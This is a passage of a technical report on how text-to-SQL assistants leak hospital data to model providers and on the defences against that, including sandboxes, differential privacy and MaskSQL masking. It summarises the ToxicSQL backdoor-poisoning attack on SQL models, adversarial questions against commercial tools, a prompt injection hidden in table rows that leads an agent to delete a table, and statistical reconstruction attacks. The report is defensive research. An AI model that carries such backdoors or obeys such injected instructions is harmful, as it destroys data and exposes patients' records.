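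Error messages are harder to judge. Suppose the model writes `hiv_status = 'positive'`, although the column holds whole numbers. PostgreSQL replies:

```
ERROR:  invalid input syntax for type integer: "positive"
```

The quoted word is the model's own, so returning this message reveals nothing about any patient. But suppose the hospital stores admission dates as text, and a clerk once typed "around Easter". A query that converts the column to proper dates stops at that row:

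```
ERROR:  invalid input syntax for type date: "around Easter"
```

This time the quoted value comes from a patient's record. The two messages have the same form, so a filter cannot identify the safe one by its wording.

Queries that write to the database can produce worse error messages. In *Row data is reflected in DETAIL message when constraints fail on insert/update*, a 2019 thread on a PostgreSQL mailing list, a user tried to save a person's record without an email address. The database rejected it with an error message that showed the rest of the row, including the person's first and last names. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a blog series on PostgreSQL's settings, shows a similar message that contains an email address already in the table.

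A query plan is the database's description of how it will carry out a query. A tool might send one to the model to ask why a query is slow. Shortened, a plan for a question about one patient looks like this:

```
Seq Scan on patients  (rows=1)
  Filter: (name = 'Daniel Reyes'::text)
```

The plan repeats the name from the query. If the tool had sent the model "patient X" and put the real name back locally, as the system by Abedini and colleagues does with its symbols, returning the plan would reveal the real name to the model. The row figure is an estimate from the planner's stored statistics. If the database runs the query while recording the plan, the plan also gives the true number of rows, which could be the count the tool had withheld.

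The last route is the conversation history, which a tool normally resends with each new question. If the doctor gets the answer 37 and then asks in the same chat how many beds are free, the tool sends the 37 along with the new question. The provider already has that number if its own model wrote the first answer. But if the tool wrote the answer locally and saved it in the chat, the provider first receives it with the second question.

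### What datasight and LouieAI promise

The tool datasight turns questions into SQL and then has the model explain the answer. Its documentation, *What the AI sees*, lists "small result samples", typically a few rows, among the data sent to the model. According to the same document, every follow-up resends the full chat, including anything sensitive in it, until the user starts a new chat.

The list of what datasight does not send includes the statement "Raw data values are never uploaded". The next sentence makes an exception for the result samples, but these consist of raw values whenever a query selects columns instead of computing a total. Keeping the samples small gives little protection, because a question about one patient usually has a one-row answer, and a sample of a few rows contains all of it.

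LouieAI, an assistant for data analysts, has three privacy levels. NO_LLM sends nothing to a model, METADATA is the middle level, and DATA lets the model see table values. Louie's *LLM Authorization* first describes METADATA as "Only questions and database schemas are sent to the LLM". Further down the page, it lists "User query, database schema, and previous outputs" as what the model receives, still with "no table values". It also lists "minor leakage", such as the analyst's intent and special values in queries.

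The documentation does not define "previous outputs", and customers should not have to guess what it means. If the term covers only the SQL that the model wrote earlier, the two descriptions nearly agree, but if it includes answers, table values would reach the model provider. The narrower reading seems more likely, because at this level the analyst "does all data interpretation".

datasight sends more than LouieAI's METADATA setting appears to, but its documentation is clearer about it. It advises customers who cannot accept this to run a local model or use a hosted service under a data-processing agreement. A customer could check either tool by adding an invented patient with an unusual name to a test database, asking a question whose answer contains the name, and then asking something unrelated in the same chat. If the name turns up in a log of the requests, the tool sends results back.

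### What the model's code can do

A metadata-only tool withholds the rows from the model but runs the model's code in the same environment as the data. Confidentiality therefore also depends on which data that code is allowed to read and where it is allowed to send it.

Ordinary code can leak data without anyone intending it. If a manager asks for a map of where patients live, the model may write a Python script that looks up each address on a public mapping website. The website's owner then receives the patients' addresses, even though the model never sees them. One application that Pawlak and colleagues describe works similarly, with less sensitive data. It finds French companies with room for solar panels, and its generated code sends the coordinates of each company's site to two public map services.

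Someone may also have tampered with the model. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, tested this with an attack called ToxicSQL. They added about 31 harmful examples to the 7,000 ordinary ones (0.44 per cent) in the training data of T5-Base, a small open model, so that it would behave normally until a question contained a hidden signal. The model then returned a harmful query that ran successfully for 79.41 per cent of the test questions with the signal. These queries ignored the condition in the user's question, so a request for some of the patients would return all of them.

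At that rate the tampering noticeably lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, from 61.5 to 56.3 per cent. With ten times as many harmful examples, accuracy was almost back to normal and the attack succeeded more often. The attack also worked on newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. None of the three code checkers that Lin and colleagues considered would have caught the harmful queries. This is only weak evidence that security software would miss them, because at least one of the checkers mainly checks layout and flagged only a missing line break.

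The attack requires someone to interfere with a model's training or replace the model with a tampered copy. A hospital that uses a large provider's model relies on the provider to prevent this, while a hospital that downloads an open model to keep its questions private has to trust whoever last trained it.

Users can make a model produce harmful queries even if the model itself is not malicious. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that specially worded questions could do this in two commercial tools. One of the tools ran the queries and disclosed the name of its database account.

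Sending query results back to the model also exposes it to malicious instructions stored in the rows. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads such an instruction in a product description while summarising products, and deletes the table. If no row data reaches the model, instructions in the rows can't reach it either, so withholding that data protects the database from this attack as well as keeping its contents confidential.

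### Restricting what the code can reach

The simplest restriction is a read-only account, which stops generated SQL from changing or deleting data and keeps the tool from triggering error messages that print a row the database refused to save. It does not limit how much the code can read, so it would not block ToxicSQL's query for all the patients. The account should therefore cover only the data the user is allowed to see. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, list shared accounts with broader rights than the user's among the weaknesses of data agents. This setup takes more administration, and the agent needs somewhere else to save its working files. *Agentao* suggests a read-only folder for the data and a separate folder for the files the agent creates.

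Generated Python needs to run in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can access. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025) describes one that blocks access to the network, file system and operating system, and offers only approved libraries. In that sandbox, the manager's map would fail unless the hospital kept its own copy of the address data.

Pawlak and colleagues allow a controlled exception, in which all outside traffic passes through a program that permits only listed services and logs the data sent out. The list limits who can receive data, but an approved mapping service would still receive the patients' addresses.

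A tool can also avoid running generated code. The model fills in a short form stating which column to group by, what to count and how to sort, and a program written by the developers carries out the request. Users can then ask only for what that program supports. Pawlak and colleagues count text-to-SQL as an example of this safer approach, but this overstates its safety, because SQL run under an account with excessive permissions can delete a table.

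None of these measures stops the tool from copying the code's output into the next prompt. A sandbox with no network connection still has to return its result to another program, which may be connected to the provider.

### Keeping results out of the model's view

The tool can send the model a fixed error code instead of the error message. PostgreSQL has a code for each kind of error; 22007, for example, means a badly formed date. That code shows that a date conversion failed without revealing that the record reads "around Easter".

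PostgreSQL's "terse" setting doesn't remove data from the errors a text-to-SQL tool receives. It shortens only what the server writes to its own log, whereas the tool receives errors over its connection to the database. It also leaves the main line of the message intact, where "around Easter" appears. Shay, who maintains software that connects programs to PostgreSQL, complained in the 2019 thread that the setting removes useful hints along with the personal data. Fixed codes have the same drawback, since a model repairs a query faster when the error identifies which part failed.

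A good compromise is to return the full text only for errors the database finds before it reads any rows, such as faulty syntax or a column that does not exist. The software by Pawlak and colleagues does roughly this. By default it returns syntax errors once, and it sends logs and samples of output only if the application enables this.

Fixed error codes protect against accidents better than against a dishonest provider. The provider's model writes the query, so it could write one that fails only if a particular patient is HIV-positive, and the error code would then reveal the patient's status. Capping retries limits how often this can happen.

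The hospital could instead have a small local model make the repairs, giving it the full error messages. The evidence that small models are good enough is encouraging but limited. In a test by Pawlak and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop wrote correct programs every time, taking about 23 seconds for each, but the test covered only three tasks and one dataset. On complicated bank statements, a smaller hosted model kept choosing the wrong rows, and they needed a larger one.

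Summaries are easier to keep local. In the system by Yuan and colleagues, the model writes a template with gaps, such as "The hospital admitted {n} patients with HIV", and local software fills them in. Producing the final wording needs no model, so the panel that judges it can be left out to protect privacy. When people checked 200 of the summaries, the templates reported the query results correctly 98 per cent of the time. Charts can work the same way, with the model naming the columns and local software drawing the bars. The doctor still has to interpret the result, because filling in a template doesn't involve checking whether a figure looks odd.

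Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, posted in November 2025, applies the idea to agents that use many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Usually every result passes through the model on its way between tools. Anthropic proposes that the model write a program to move the data directly, so that the model sees only what the program prints or returns. For sensitive data, the software around the model can also replace email addresses, phone numbers and names with tokens, then restore the real values when the data reaches the next tool. A security blog post, mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), welcomes this as a "hard boundary" between injected instructions and the real data.

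That is too strong, because the boundary depends on software recognising every personal detail. The rest of the design is only a default, since the model writes the program, including what it prints. Anthropic's example shows the model five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. This greatly reduces cost, which is the post's main concern, but in a table of patients it would expose five people.

Confidentiality also depends on whose computer runs the program. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a hosted version, which filters web results before they reach the model. According to Agno's *Code Execution Tool*, a guide from a maker of agent software, Anthropic keeps uploaded files and output from this service for up to 30 days. The provider can therefore hold data that the model never receives. A hospital that wants to avoid this has to run the code on its own machines.

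The strictest recent design, described in *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026), gives a hosted model no feedback from real data. The model experiments on an empty copy of the database, where it can read errors in full and try again. When it finishes, the software saves the successful steps as a fixed procedure and runs them on the real data without calling any model. If that run fails, only the user sees the error.

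Dahl tried this on a collection of chess games. The model made 14 attempts at individual steps to prepare one dataset. Three failed, one was unnecessary, and the other ten produced a table of 3,064 games. Dahl later reran the same procedure for a shorter period without a model.

Testing on an empty database cannot reveal every fault. With no rows, a date conversion that would fail on "around Easter" runs without error, and a badly written link between tables that would count some patients twice appears correct. Invented rows would expose some of these faults. OpenSAFELY, a system for research on English medical records, already has researchers develop their programs on randomly generated dummy data before running them on the real records.

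In Dahl's design, the user can still send data back to the model by describing the output. The first real run printed the chess moves with stray quotation marks, and Dahl had to ask the model to remove the marks, which revealed only a formatting fault. A hospital analyst with a similar problem might type that the HIV total looks wrong because Daniel Reyes appears in it twice, which would link a named patient to HIV.

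## How separate statistics can reveal individual records

A hospital might let the model provider see totals but never rows. Although each total describes a group and contains no names, several totals about the same patients can together reveal something about one of them that no single total does.

This risk arises when a tool puts column profiles in its prompts, or when it sends query results back to the model to be explained or charted. A bare schema doesn't carry the risk because it contains no counts or averages to combine.

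### Subtracting one total from another

Suppose the doctor asks how many patients on a ward are HIV-positive, and the answer is 7. Daniel Reyes is leaving that afternoon, so the doctor then asks for the count without him. The answer is 6, so Reyes is HIV-positive. If it had stayed at 7, he would be negative. Either way, a provider that receives both answers learns his status by comparing them, which statisticians call differencing.

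Counts of 1,800 and 1,799 reveal as much about him as counts of 7 and 6. The second question could exclude patients over 90 instead of naming him, and anyone who knows that Reyes is the only patient that old could do the same subtraction. Averages can also reveal individual values. If ten employees earn $50,000 on average, and the average rises to $52,000 when an eleventh joins, the new employee earns $72,000.

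A single statistic can reveal an individual record if it is recomputed after the database changes. For example, a tool might recompute its column profiles every night, and the number of patients with `hiv_status = 1` might rise from 1,800 to 1,801. At a large hospital that registers many patients a day, this would show only how many of the new patients were positive, but at a clinic that registers one patient a day, it would reveal each new patient's status.

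### Solving for the missing values

Suppose a profile of three patients' ages gives a minimum of 25, a median of 30 and a mean of 40. The youngest patient is 25 and the middle one is 30. A mean of 40 implies that the three ages add up to 120, so the oldest patient must be $120 - 25 - 30 = 65$, even though the profile did not include that age.

This is a small reconstruction attack, which recovers individual records by finding the rows that fit a set of statistics. With more rows, there are usually several solutions. For example, if five patients have a minimum age of 25, a median of 30, a maximum of 65 and a mean of 40, the two unknown ages add up to 80. One must be between 25 and 30, so the other is between 50 and 55. Six sets of ages in whole years are possible, but the statistics still reveal that one patient is between 50 and 55. If the profile also gives the standard deviation to one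 decimal place, only one set fits.

The solved ages have no names, so an observer needs background knowledge to tell whose they are. A profile that summarises each column separately also doesn't show which of the five patients has HIV, unless all or none of them do. A query result such as a table of HIV-positive patients by ward, age and sex connects the columns, so query results are usually more dangerous than column profiles. Column profiles mainly expose small tables and the people at the ends of a range, as in the membership inference test on wines.

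### Why slightly wrong totals may not help

Adding small errors to the totals before the hospital sends them does not protect the table if an attacker can get enough totals. Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved this in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*.

Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result with a table of $n$ people, each with a secret value of 1 or 0, such as HIV status. The attacker already knows enough about the people to tell them apart. Each question asks how many people with certain characteristics have the value 1, and each answer may be wrong by up to $E$ people. There are two attacks:

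| | Exhaustive attack | Efficient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Counts needed | $2^n$, one for every possible group | a fixed multiple of $n$, for random groups |
| Secrets the attacker gets wrong | at most $4E$ | at most a fixed multiple of $E^2$ |
| Error that still lets the attacker recover 80 per cent | 5 per cent of $n$ | well below $\sqrt{n}$ |

In the exhaustive attack, the attacker collects a count for every possible group and picks any list of secrets that matches every count to within $E$. The proof shows that every such list is mostly right.

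With 100 patients and an error of up to 5 in each answer, a list that fits all the answers can be wrong about at most 20 patients. If the attacker's list were wrong about 21, at least 11 of the mistakes would go the same way, for example 11 HIV-positive patients listed as negative. The attacker has an approximate count of HIV-positive patients for every group, including the group of exactly those 11. The true count for that group is 11, and the list gives 0. But both numbers must be within 5 of the answer the attacker received, so they can't be more than 10 apart. The attacker doesn't need to know which group would expose a bad list, because the list has to fit the answers for every group.

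Nobody could carry out this attack on 100 patients, since $2^{100}$ has 31 digits. The efficient attack uses far fewer groups, chosen at random, and doesn't search every possible list. It lets each secret be any fraction between 0 and 1, uses a standard method called linear programming to find fractions that fit the answers, and rounds each one to 0 or 1. If two lists disagree about $d$ people, their counts for a random group typically differ by about $\sqrt{d}$, because some disagreements cancel. Errors smaller than that cannot hide the difference. For 10,000 patients, $\sqrt{10{,}000}$ is 100, so totals accurate to within a few patients would expose nearly everyone.

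According to Cohen and colleagues, the efficient version of the attack still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. Groups defined by ordinary combinations of characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can work in place of truly random ones. Some of the same researchers used the method to recover data from versions of Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical questions without exposing anyone.

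The attack has limits too. Histograms of a single column don't combine in this way, and much less noise can protect them. A provider would also need thousands of varied totals to attack a table of 10,000 patients. One query that groups patients by ward, age and sex can return hundreds of totals, but real questions cluster around a few topics, and the patients change while the totals accumulate. A ward of 30 patients is much easier to attack than the whole hospital.

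A method can also prevent reconstruction without protecting privacy. For example, a hospital could compute all its totals from a random half of its patients. An attacker could then recover at most about three quarters of the secrets (the half in the sample and, by lucky guesses, half of the rest), but the patients in the sample would have no protection.

### The 2010 census

The largest test of reconstruction used the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about 308.7 million people. Many of these statistics covered single census blocks, the smallest areas on the Bureau's maps, and some blocks have only one resident. The Bureau was much stricter with individual records, releasing only a sample and giving no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people. Its main protection for the tables was to swap some households between places before producing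 them.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to reconstruct individual records from 34 census tables. The tables contain about 5 billion statistics on sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity, or roughly 16 for each person in the country.

The simplest case is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with a single resident. One table shows that this person is White, another that the block's one White resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Anyone can combine these tables into a description that no single table contains.

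For larger blocks, the researchers treated every published figure as an equation. The count of each type of record must be a whole number, and the counts must add up to the published totals. Standard optimisation software then looked for a set of records that satisfied all the equations. For one Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set of records satisfies them. It includes only one man aged 67 to 69, who is White, so a neighbour who knows his age can look up his race.

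The number of reconstructions that fit the tables is a poor guide to how uncertain the records are. Thirty blocks with two possible reconstructions each have more than a billion combined reconstructions, even if the two for each block differ only slightly. Muralidhar (2022) relied on this number in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objecting to an earlier version of the study that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so an attacker has no reason to believe any one of them.

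Abowd and colleagues therefore calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. With ages in 38 groups, 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one possible solution. Across the country, at most 20.1 per cent of records could differ between solutions. An attacker could do this calculation too, because it needs only the published tables.

The researchers then compared their reconstruction with the actual census responses. It matched 91.9 per cent of records on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6 per cent when the exact age had to match as well.

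To attach names, they matched the reconstructed records to two lists of people by block, sex and age. They counted a person as re-identified if the reconstructed race and ethnicity were also correct. One list combined commercial databases from around 2010. The other came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with excellent information.

| Source of names | People listed | Linked to a record | Re-identified | Share of list re-identified | Share of links correct |
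|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 286.7 million | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 23.9% | 41.2% |
| Census responses | 276.0 million | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 75.5% | 77.9% |

### How much of the match was chance

These totals are less alarming because an attacker could guess many of the same answers. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) made this objection to the Bureau's earlier report of exact matches for 46.48 per cent of reconstructed people.

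They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people drawn at random from the national mix of ages and sexes. A randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on a block 52.6 per cent of the time, mainly because many people live on large blocks where almost every combination occurs. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8 per cent of the time. Together the two guesses would match 40.9 per cent of people, not far below the Bureau's figure. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* likewise predicts that each person belongs to the majority race of their block, and argues that census data is supposed to make such inferences possible.

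Abowd and colleagues object on technical grounds that the simulation lets many guesses match the same resident, while their own method uses each resident only once. But their results support its main point. With the commercial names, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block was right for 45.9 per cent of links, compared with only 41.2 per cent for the reconstruction. The national re-identification figures therefore don't show that the tables exposed anyone.

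The Bureau's better reply is that averages obscure the risk to particular people. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7 per cent of residents identified as White alone in 2020, so anyone can guess that a particular resident is White. The census has not exposed her, because that guess doesn't depend on her own record, just as the inference about smokers and lung cancer doesn't depend on any one smoker's record.

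The researchers therefore looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. With names from commercial data, the reconstruction gave the correct race and ethnicity for 95.4 per cent of the people it could link. Guessing the most common answer on the block was right for 3.3 per cent, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was right for 20.9 per cent.

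The abstract applies the 95 per cent to all 3.4 million, which overstates the attack's success. Even with the best list of names, the attack linked 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million. The researchers also used the real responses to select this group. An attacker would have to choose people by their reconstructed race, and the Bureau's swapping would make some of those choices wrong. The Bureau paid for and supervised the study, which defends the Bureau's decision to change methods.

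Even so, the evidence that the tables reveal records is strong, and the critics partly agree. Ruggles and Van Riper write that one set of tables "can easily be rearranged into individual-level format" with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact ages. They still object that age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available elsewhere. That objection is reasonable for most people. Abowd and colleagues answer that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a flat with more tenants than the lease allows, but they did not test it on any of these.

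*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) addresses another of the critics' points, that an intruder can't tell which reconstructed records are correct. The paper's program starts with random rows and adjusts them until their statistics resemble the published ones. It repeats this 100 times with new random rows, then ranks each reconstructed row by how often it appears. A row that appears often is probably needed to match the published statistics.

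The test used artificial census records, since the real ones are secret, and compared the program's results with guesses from people who knew the population of the country, the state, the county or the neighbourhood. The program beat all of these guesses except those based on knowledge of the neighbourhood, and it beat those too when it started from the same knowledge. Rows that the program ranked higher were more likely to be real. The program could run on an ordinary desktop computer.

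The ranking shows an attacker which rows are more likely to be correct than others, but not how likely any row is to be correct. *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023) reports experiments in which the ranking could not guide re-identification. The two results are compatible because reconstructing a real row and identifying the person it describes are separate steps.

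Counting correct answers could miss a serious leak of HIV status, as with the chief executive's salary. If 1.2 per cent of patients are positive, guessing "negative" for everyone is right 98.8 per cent of the time. An attack that correctly identified ten positive patients would hardly change that score.

### Which protections hold

Limiting who can read the rows does not solve this problem. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that privacy is difficult to protect in statistics even when an organisation controls access to its data perfectly. Statistical offices have therefore developed methods that change or withhold the figures themselves.

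The most familiar safeguard is a minimum group size. The hospital might refuse to release any count below 5. This blocks a question about one patient but doesn't prevent differencing, because 7 and 6 are both above the minimum.

Suppression leaves small figures blank in a table. Suppose three wards have 12, 15 and 1 HIV-positive patients, and the hospital hides the 1 but prints the total of 28. Anyone can recover the 1 by subtracting 12 and 15 from 28. The hospital has to hide a second ward's figure, such as the 12, so that the reader learns only that the two hidden figures add up to 13. This can work in a printed report, where somebody can check all the tables together. It fails in a tool that keeps answering questions, because the next user may ask for the first two wards combined, get 27, and subtract that from 28 to find the 1.

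Thorough suppression also removes a lot of information. Abowd and colleagues estimated that the rules from the 1980 census would have blanked up to 83.8 per cent of the cells in the four tables that states use to draw voting districts. Even then, the rules would not have guaranteed protection against reconstruction, because they did not include hiding a second figure.

Rounding to the nearest 5 hides the difference between 7 and 6, since both become 5. But someone who can choose the questions can reveal it by adding to both counts a patient from another ward whom they know to be positive. The true counts are then 8 and 7, which round to 10 and 5. The rounded counts can differ only if the true counts do, so Reyes must be positive. Rounding also changes each figure by at most 2, far less than the error needed to stop the efficient attack on 10,000 patients.

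Another approach is to keep a record of past questions and refuse any new one that, combined with them, would isolate one person. This would block the question that leaves out Reyes. But a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose somebody has learned that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carla is $100,000, and then asks for the highest salary among Ann and Ben. An answer of $100,000 wouldn't reveal Carla's salary, but a lower answer would show that she earns $100,000. If the system refuses only when the answer is lower, the refusal reveals her salary too.

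The system can avoid this by deciding whether to answer without looking at the data, but then it has to refuse many harmless questions. It must also keep a single history of questions for all users, since two colleagues could ask one question each and compare answers. It also has no record of what people have learned elsewhere, such as from the annual report.

The method with a general guarantee is random noise in an amount calibrated to one person's influence, together with a limit on the total. One patient can change a count by at most 1. Adding noise from a suitable distribution with a typical size of $1/\varepsilon$ makes the count $\varepsilon$-differentially private, and the privacy losses of separate answers add up:

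$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_k.$$

The privacy budget is the largest total $\varepsilon$ the hospital will accept. With a budget of 1, it could release ten counts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, with a typical error of 10. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Reyes is positive, one count that includes him could raise that to at most 52.5 per cent. The count without him doesn't depend on his record, so it doesn't raise that limit. If all ten counts included him, the limit would be 73 per cent.

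Without a budget, someone could remove most of the noise by asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers, which would cut the typical error to a tenth. Under a budget, the hospital has to stop answering at some point or plan for many answers by making each one noisier. A thousand counts under the same budget would each have a typical error of 1,000 patients. If the hospital accepts a slightly weaker guarantee, more careful accounting lets the error grow roughly with the square root of the number of answers, rather than in proportion to it.

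The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. To compare it with swapping, Abowd and colleagues applied several methods to the 2010 data and repeated their attack with the commercial names. The last column covers the exposed group described above.

| Protection | Records matched, by age group | Correct race and ethnicity among linked people in the exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.4% |
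| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Differential privacy as used in 2020 | 36.6% | 21.7% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block | not given | 20.9% |

Differential privacy made the attack about as accurate as guessing. Swapping half of all homes left the attack more accurate than that and damaged most of the statistics more. Ruggles and Van Riper object that differential privacy adds error to every figure below the state level, which makes the census less useful for research on health and the economy. Both sides are describing the same trade-off, because accurate figures for very small groups also reveal information about the people in them.

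A hospital has an easier choice than the Bureau because only its own staff need accurate figures. It can show the doctor the exact count of 7 and send the provider a noisy count, or none. Noise with a typical size of 10 would make the ward's count useless but would hardly change a profile showing that about 1,800 of 150,000 patients are positive, and that profile is enough for a model to write a query. The privacy budget has to cover everything the provider receives from all users, for as long as it might keep the figures.

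### Whether a language model can spot the danger

Recognising which questions are dangerous together takes judgement, so some researchers have tried using language models to do it. *SecureSQL* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on 932 cases in 34 fields, including medicine, law and finance, asking whether answering would leak protected data. The best model was right 61.7 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for people. Most models did about as well as chance, or worse, and asking them to reason step by step made no significant difference. These models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

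*SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer conversations, with questions that are harmless separately but not together. In one example, a school forbids anyone to see which pupils have a learning disability. A user asks for the names of all the pupils, then for the names of those with no disability recorded. Bob is on the first list but not the second, so the user can infer that he has a learning disability.

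They also trained small models to do better. Another language model invented harmful and harmless conversations and wrote out the reasoning for each. The small models were trained on these and then on their own answers, with a program marking both the safety decision and the SQL. The table shows how often three models made the right decision, which for a harmless conversation means allowing it.

| Conversation | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B after training |
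|---|---|---|---|
| Two lists that reveal a name by subtraction | 92.0% | 52.0% | 96.0% |
| Totals that reveal a value together | 50.0% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| Harmless | 90.7% | 57.3% | 84.3% |
| All types, including seven others | 79.1% | 52.4% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o usually noticed attacks that used two lists but missed half of those that used totals, the type closest to the doctor's 7 and 6. The gap is large, but the figures are rough because the percentages imply only about 25 to 30 conversations of each type. Current models reason much better than GPT-4o and would probably catch more.

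The trained model's score overstates how well it would do on other conversations, because its training conversations came from the same process as the test. On the SecureSQL cases, which came from a different process, training raised its accuracy only from 54.9 to 64.4 per cent. The trained model also refused about one in six harmless conversations, which would frustrate hospital staff.

A hosted model is unsuitable for protecting data from its own provider, because it would have to receive the questions, the rules and the earlier answers to judge them. A small model on the hospital's own computers avoids that problem, and Liu and colleagues designed theirs to run privately. It could warn a doctor that the next question would single out a patient. But it has access only to the current conversation, so it would not detect the risk if two colleagues each asked for one of the lists.

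## Replacing names with symbols before sending

A small model on the hospital's own computers can also disguise the doctor's question before it goes to the provider. Abedini and colleagues built their system, MaskSQL, on the observation that a hosted model can write correct SQL without being told what a database is about. It needs to be given which words in the question refer to which columns, but `hiv_status` could just as well be called C3.

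The hospital first sets a policy on what counts as sensitive. The strictest policy covers every table name, column name and value.

### The doctor's question in symbols

MaskSQL would handle the question about HIV admissions in six steps, of which only the fourth involves the provider:

1. A small local model scores every table and column for relevance to the question, and the software drops the low scorers. In the tests it kept up to four tables, so all three of the hospital's would remain.
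2. A second local model, with 7 billion parameters, picks out "New York Hospital" and "positive" as values and links them to `Hospital.name` and `Patients.hiv_status`. It then links "patients", "admit" and "HIV status" to the tables and the column they refer to.
3. Ordinary software replaces each linked word with a symbol (T for a table, C for a column, V for a value) and keeps a private list of what the symbols mean.
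4. The hosted model receives the masked question and the masked schema and writes a query in symbols. A second request asks it to check the query.
5. Local software looks up each symbol in the list and puts the real name back.
6. The software runs the query on the real database and shows the result to the local model, which can fix remaining mistakes, such as comparing `hiv_status` with the word "positive" instead of the number 1.

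The masked question reads:

```
How many T1 did the V1 T3 with C3 as V2?
```

MaskSQL adds that V1 is a value from column C7 and that V2 is a value from column C3. The hosted model might then return:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT T1.C1)
FROM T3
JOIN T1 ON T3.C10 = T1.C1
JOIN T2 ON T3.C11 = T2.C6
WHERE T2.C7 = 'V1'
  AND T1.C3 = 'V2';
```

This is the query from the start of the report with the names taken out. If the linking works, the provider receives neither the hospital's name nor the word "HIV". Any word the local model fails to link stays in the prompt as the doctor typed it.

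### What masking cost in accuracy

Abedini and colleagues tested MaskSQL on 300 BIRD benchmark questions chosen because they need complicated SQL, such as nested queries and several joins. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, wrote the SQL, and Qwen2.5-7B handled the local steps.

| Method | What the provider receives | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | nothing | 34.33% |
| Best fully local method | nothing | 50.66% |
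| MaskSQL, everything sensitive | masked question and schema | 55.66% |
| MaskSQL, only people's names, occupations and locations sensitive | partly masked question and schema | 62.66% |
| GPT-4.1 without masking | full question and schema | 75.66% |

With full masking, the model answered 60 fewer of the 300 questions correctly, a drop of 20 percentage points. It still beat the best local method, but only by 15 questions, and a different selection of questions could plausibly eliminate that lead.

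With masking, the small model has to work out what each word refers to, a task a large model could otherwise do using the names. If the doctor asks about patients with pneumonia and the small model links "pneumonia" to `treatment` instead of `diagnosis`, GPT-4.1 is unlikely to detect the mistake, because its input contains only two text columns called C4 and C5. The final local repair catches many of these mistakes. Without it, accuracy fell to 35.33 per cent.

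### How much stayed hidden

The first of the test's two privacy measures is the share of sensitive words masked. MaskSQL masked 61.36 per cent of those in the questions, so nearly four in ten went to the provider unchanged. Abedini and colleagues cite earlier research in which small models linked words to columns about as well as large ones, but that accuracy does not seem good enough here.

For the second measure, GPT-4.1 played the attacker. It received each masked question and schema and tried to infer the original words. It failed for 75.47 per cent of the masked words. Multiplying the two gives the share of sensitive words that stayed hidden:

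$$0.6136 \times 0.7547 \approx 0.46.$$

Out of 100 sensitive words, about 39 were sent in plain text, the attacker recovered another 15, and 46 stayed hidden. The doctor's question has five sensitive terms, so at that rate two or three would stay hidden.

The multiplication assumes that both figures cover the same masked words, which may not be quite true. The first includes only words that were sensitive, while the second also includes any that MaskSQL masked unnecessarily. Both figures are also averages over questions, so the true share is a little above 46 per cent if, as seems likely, the attacker did best on questions where MaskSQL had missed many sensitive words.

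The same calculation works for three other versions of the system:

| Version | Sensitive words masked | Masked words the attacker missed | Stayed hidden | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 61% | 75% | 46% | 55.66% |
| Names, occupations and locations only | 34% | 71% | 24% | 62.66% |
| Small model rewrites the question in one step | 65% | 87% | 57% | 47.00% |
| Perfect masking, using a checked list of sensitive words | 100% | 86% | 86% | not given |

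The last row shows that finding the sensitive words is the larger problem, because when all of them were masked, the attacker recovered only about 14 per cent. The one-step version hid more than standard MaskSQL but was less accurate than the best local method, so a hospital would do better to use the local method and send nothing to the provider.

The second row is a poor fit for a hospital. "HIV status" and "positive" are not names, occupations or locations, so both would reach the provider in plain text. The hospital could define a category for diagnoses, but it would then rely on the small model to recognise them.

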